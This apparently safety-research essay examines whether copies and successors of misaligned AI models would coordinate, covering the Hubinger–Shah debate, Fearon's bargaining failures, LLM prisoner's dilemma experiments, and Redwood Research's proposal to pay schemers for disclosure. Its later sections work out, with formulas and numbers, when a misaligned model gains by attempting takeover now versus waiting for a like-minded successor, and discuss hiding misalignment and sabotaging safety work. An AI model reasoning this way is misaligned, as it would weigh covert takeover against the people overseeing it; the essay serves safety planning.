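*Parent-offspring conflict and manipulation* reports that the biologist Richard Alexander argued, also in 1974, that parents would win conflicts with their offspring. Parents are usually bigger and control the food, so he may be right about many species. But even when the parent wins, the child still wants more milk than the parent gives.

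Identical twins share essentially all their genes, so by Hamilton's rule each should value the other's offspring as much as their own. Yet they can still compete for a job or a partner. Each twin has inherited drives that normally serve the person who has them, and identical twins are probably too rare for selection to have changed those drives in their case. Copies of an AI model could compete for the same reason. If a model's goal is "my reward", two copies with identical weights will have different goals, because each will seek its own reward.

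### Shah's objection

In his 2020 post, Evan Hubinger predicted that AI models would find it very easy to coordinate, because they would be built alike and might even share their weights. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the same argument would imply that humans coordinate easily, since they are structurally very similar, yet humans still fail to coordinate and bargain. He added that even identical systems could come into conflict if their goals were indexical, meaning defined relative to whoever holds them, as when each system wants resources for itself.

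Another commenter thought rival AIs would be as similar to each other as the fighter planes of the Second World War were, and that this would be enough for Hubinger's conclusions to hold. The planes seem to me better evidence for Shah's view, because Spitfires and Messerschmitts had much the same design and their pilots still fought each other.

Hubinger accepted that AI models would probably have some indexical goals, at least when they served people who had them. But he expected the models to be much more alike than people are, and to cooperate fairly well even on indexical goals. His main concern was bargaining between a misaligned AI and people with aligned AIs, and he thought misaligned and aligned AIs were unlikely to exist at the same time. This narrows his claim more than it answers Shah. Rival groups of people could each have a loyal AI and still fail to agree, a risk that Hubinger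 acknowledged but considered smaller.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why bargaining can fail even between rational opponents. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and the stronger country has a 60% chance of winning. War is worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker, so both would do better with any division that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70. They may still fight because each has a reason to bluff about its strength, because neither trusts the other to keep the agreement, or, more rarely, because they can't divide what they want.

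*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, applies Fearon's three reasons to bargaining between people and AIs. The same reasons apply to bargaining between similar AIs. A model may find it easier to guess what its copy is thinking, which would make bluffing harder. But if it knows that it would break a promise when doing so benefited it, it has good reason to expect the same of its copy.

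### Whether similar models cooperate

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which nine language models played a prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected (the equivalent of campaigning) essentially every time. The researchers then gave each model a score that supposedly measured how similar the other player was to it. When the score was 100%, six of the nine always cooperated.

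Ana and Ben's contest shows why similarity might matter. Suppose both plan to campaign, which would give them 1 point each, and Ana considers holding back. If there is a probability *b* that Ben will make the same change, she can expect 2*b* points, because she gets 2 if he holds back too and nothing if he doesn't. Holding back is then better when

2*b* > 1

or when *b* is above one half. Kundu and colleagues derived the same threshold for their game.

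Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, Ana can treat her own choice as evidence about Ben's. Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what her choice causes, so she should campaign even against an exact copy of herself. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally and defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but this fell to zero at higher scores.

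The models' written reasoning almost always mentioned their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. This supports Hubinger's view that models with indexical goals can cooperate. But cooperation became much harder with more than two players, and the Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that supposedly came from coin tosses or die rolls. Each result is based on only ten answers.

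An earlier experiment is less encouraging. It suggests that telling a model it is playing itself doesn't guarantee more cooperation. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told four models that they were playing either themselves or "another AI agent". In each of 20 rounds, both players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60% and was divided equally, so a player got back only 0.8 points for each point contributed. When both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, each of the four models contributed an average of 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round if told it was playing itself. With reworded instructions, the differences were much smaller, and one model contributed slightly more.

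### Waiting for a successor

A model can't interact strategically with a successor that doesn't exist yet, but it could leave a takeover attempt to that successor. Hubinger thought a model expecting like-minded successors would have less reason to act early and so alert people. He added that misaligned models with the same goals could act together, which would make a failed attempt less likely. Shah agreed that similar models would be less likely to expose one another but still expected warnings, partly because a model can be deceptive without being good at hiding it.

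A third participant compared the models to a mutinous crew that keeps quiet until it is strong enough to win. The comparison works best if all the sailors want the same new captain. If each wants to be captain himself, one of them may do better by informing on the rest.

*Preparing for a warning shot* points out that a model might also act early because it expects retraining to change its values before it can take over.

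Redwood Research proposes paying a misaligned model to reveal its misalignment and stop sabotaging safety work, perhaps through a donation to a foundation that represents its interests. The model has less reason to accept if it expects its successors to pursue its goals anyway. Redwood Research argues that self-regarding preferences basically rule out such help from successors. If a model wants inputs that feel good, a successor with the same kind of preference will want them for itself.

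The model could try to train its successor to be loyal, or hope that the successor will repay it for its help. Redwood Research considers both unpromising. The company developing the model has already failed to give it the intended goals, and the model would have to succeed at the same task with its successor, in secret. The model also can't agree on terms with a successor in advance.

Redwood Research adds that many misaligned models would be unsure what they would value after reflection, and so less sure that other models would agree with them. A reader of its blog correctly objected that a model could be unsure of its own values and still expect other models to arrive at the same ones. For example, two students still working on the same sum don't know the answer, but they can be fairly confident that they will agree on it.

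Readers also questioned how different the goals would be. *Making deals with early schemers* says that two misaligned models probably won't share a goal if training picks one at random from a wide range. One reader replied on LessWrong that the first model's existence is evidence that training tends to produce its goal. In the earlier example, a forecaster considered ten possible goals and gave even odds that training always produces the same one or picks one at random. A model that starts from the same odds should put the chance that an independently trained successor shares its goal at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%.

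Another reader thought models were more likely to share some goals than others. A model that wanted to harvest all available energy could reasonably guess that the next model would want the same, but a model that wanted every chimpanzee to have six fingers on its right hand and four on its left could not.

### When waiting would make sense

Suppose a model has lasting goals and plans around its successors, which no experiment described so far has established. Let *p* be the chance that it would succeed by acting now, *w* the chance that a later model will gain control if it waits, and *s* the share of what it wants that it would then get. Leaving aside anything people might give it, waiting is better when

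*ws* > *p*

If *p* is 1% and *w* is 20%, waiting is better whenever *s* is above 5%. A model with a 55% chance of having a like-minded successor should clearly wait. So should a model whose successor's goal will be picked at random from ten that include its own, since *s* is then 10%. With a hundred possible goals, *s* falls to 1% and acting now is better. Even a model with a fairly unusual goal might therefore wait if an early attempt were very unlikely to succeed.

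If the goal is indexical, *s* can be close to zero however many models have the same kind of goal:

| | Most models share the departure | Each model has its own departure |
|---|---|---|
| The goal doesn't refer to its holder, such as "as many paperclips as possible" | Favors waiting, because a successor would want the same outcome | Favors acting early or making a deal with people, because a successor would probably want something else |
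| The goal refers to its holder, such as "my reward" | Gives little reason to wait, unless the model counts its successor as itself or expects repayment | Gives little reason to wait, for the same reason |

A model with little reason to wait might still not attempt a takeover if it wants only a high score on its current task, because doing the task well may be enough to get one. Reward-seeking is among the more plausible wrong goals for separately trained models to share, and it could be indexical in this way, with each model wanting a high score only on its own current task.

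A credible offer from people could also change the decision. If a deal would give a model 5% of what it wants, and the model believes there is a 60% chance that people will keep their word, the deal has an expected value of 3%. In the example above, that is better than acting now but worse than waiting for a like-minded successor, which has an expected value of 11%. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) argues that people and an early misaligned model have a common interest in preventing a later takeover, since neither can be confident that later models will share its goals. It also warns that if AI abilities improve very quickly, there may be little time between models too weak to need a deal and models too strong to accept one.

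The model could also refuse to help build its successor. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* doubted that it would, because the model might reason that another company's AI would do the work anyway. Companies sometimes reason this way about their competitors.

Developers could make a model's successors less likely to share its goals by varying how they train each generation. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested regenerating the data that shape a model's character, or even switching to another company's method, but warned that this would be expensive and might increase the risk, because developers would have less experience with the new methods. A cheaper option was to train smaller, more varied models just to study scheming. Changing only the random seed would be cheaper still, but probably less effective. If varying the training worked,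 a misaligned model would have less reason to wait for a successor, so developers would also need to prepare for it to act early.
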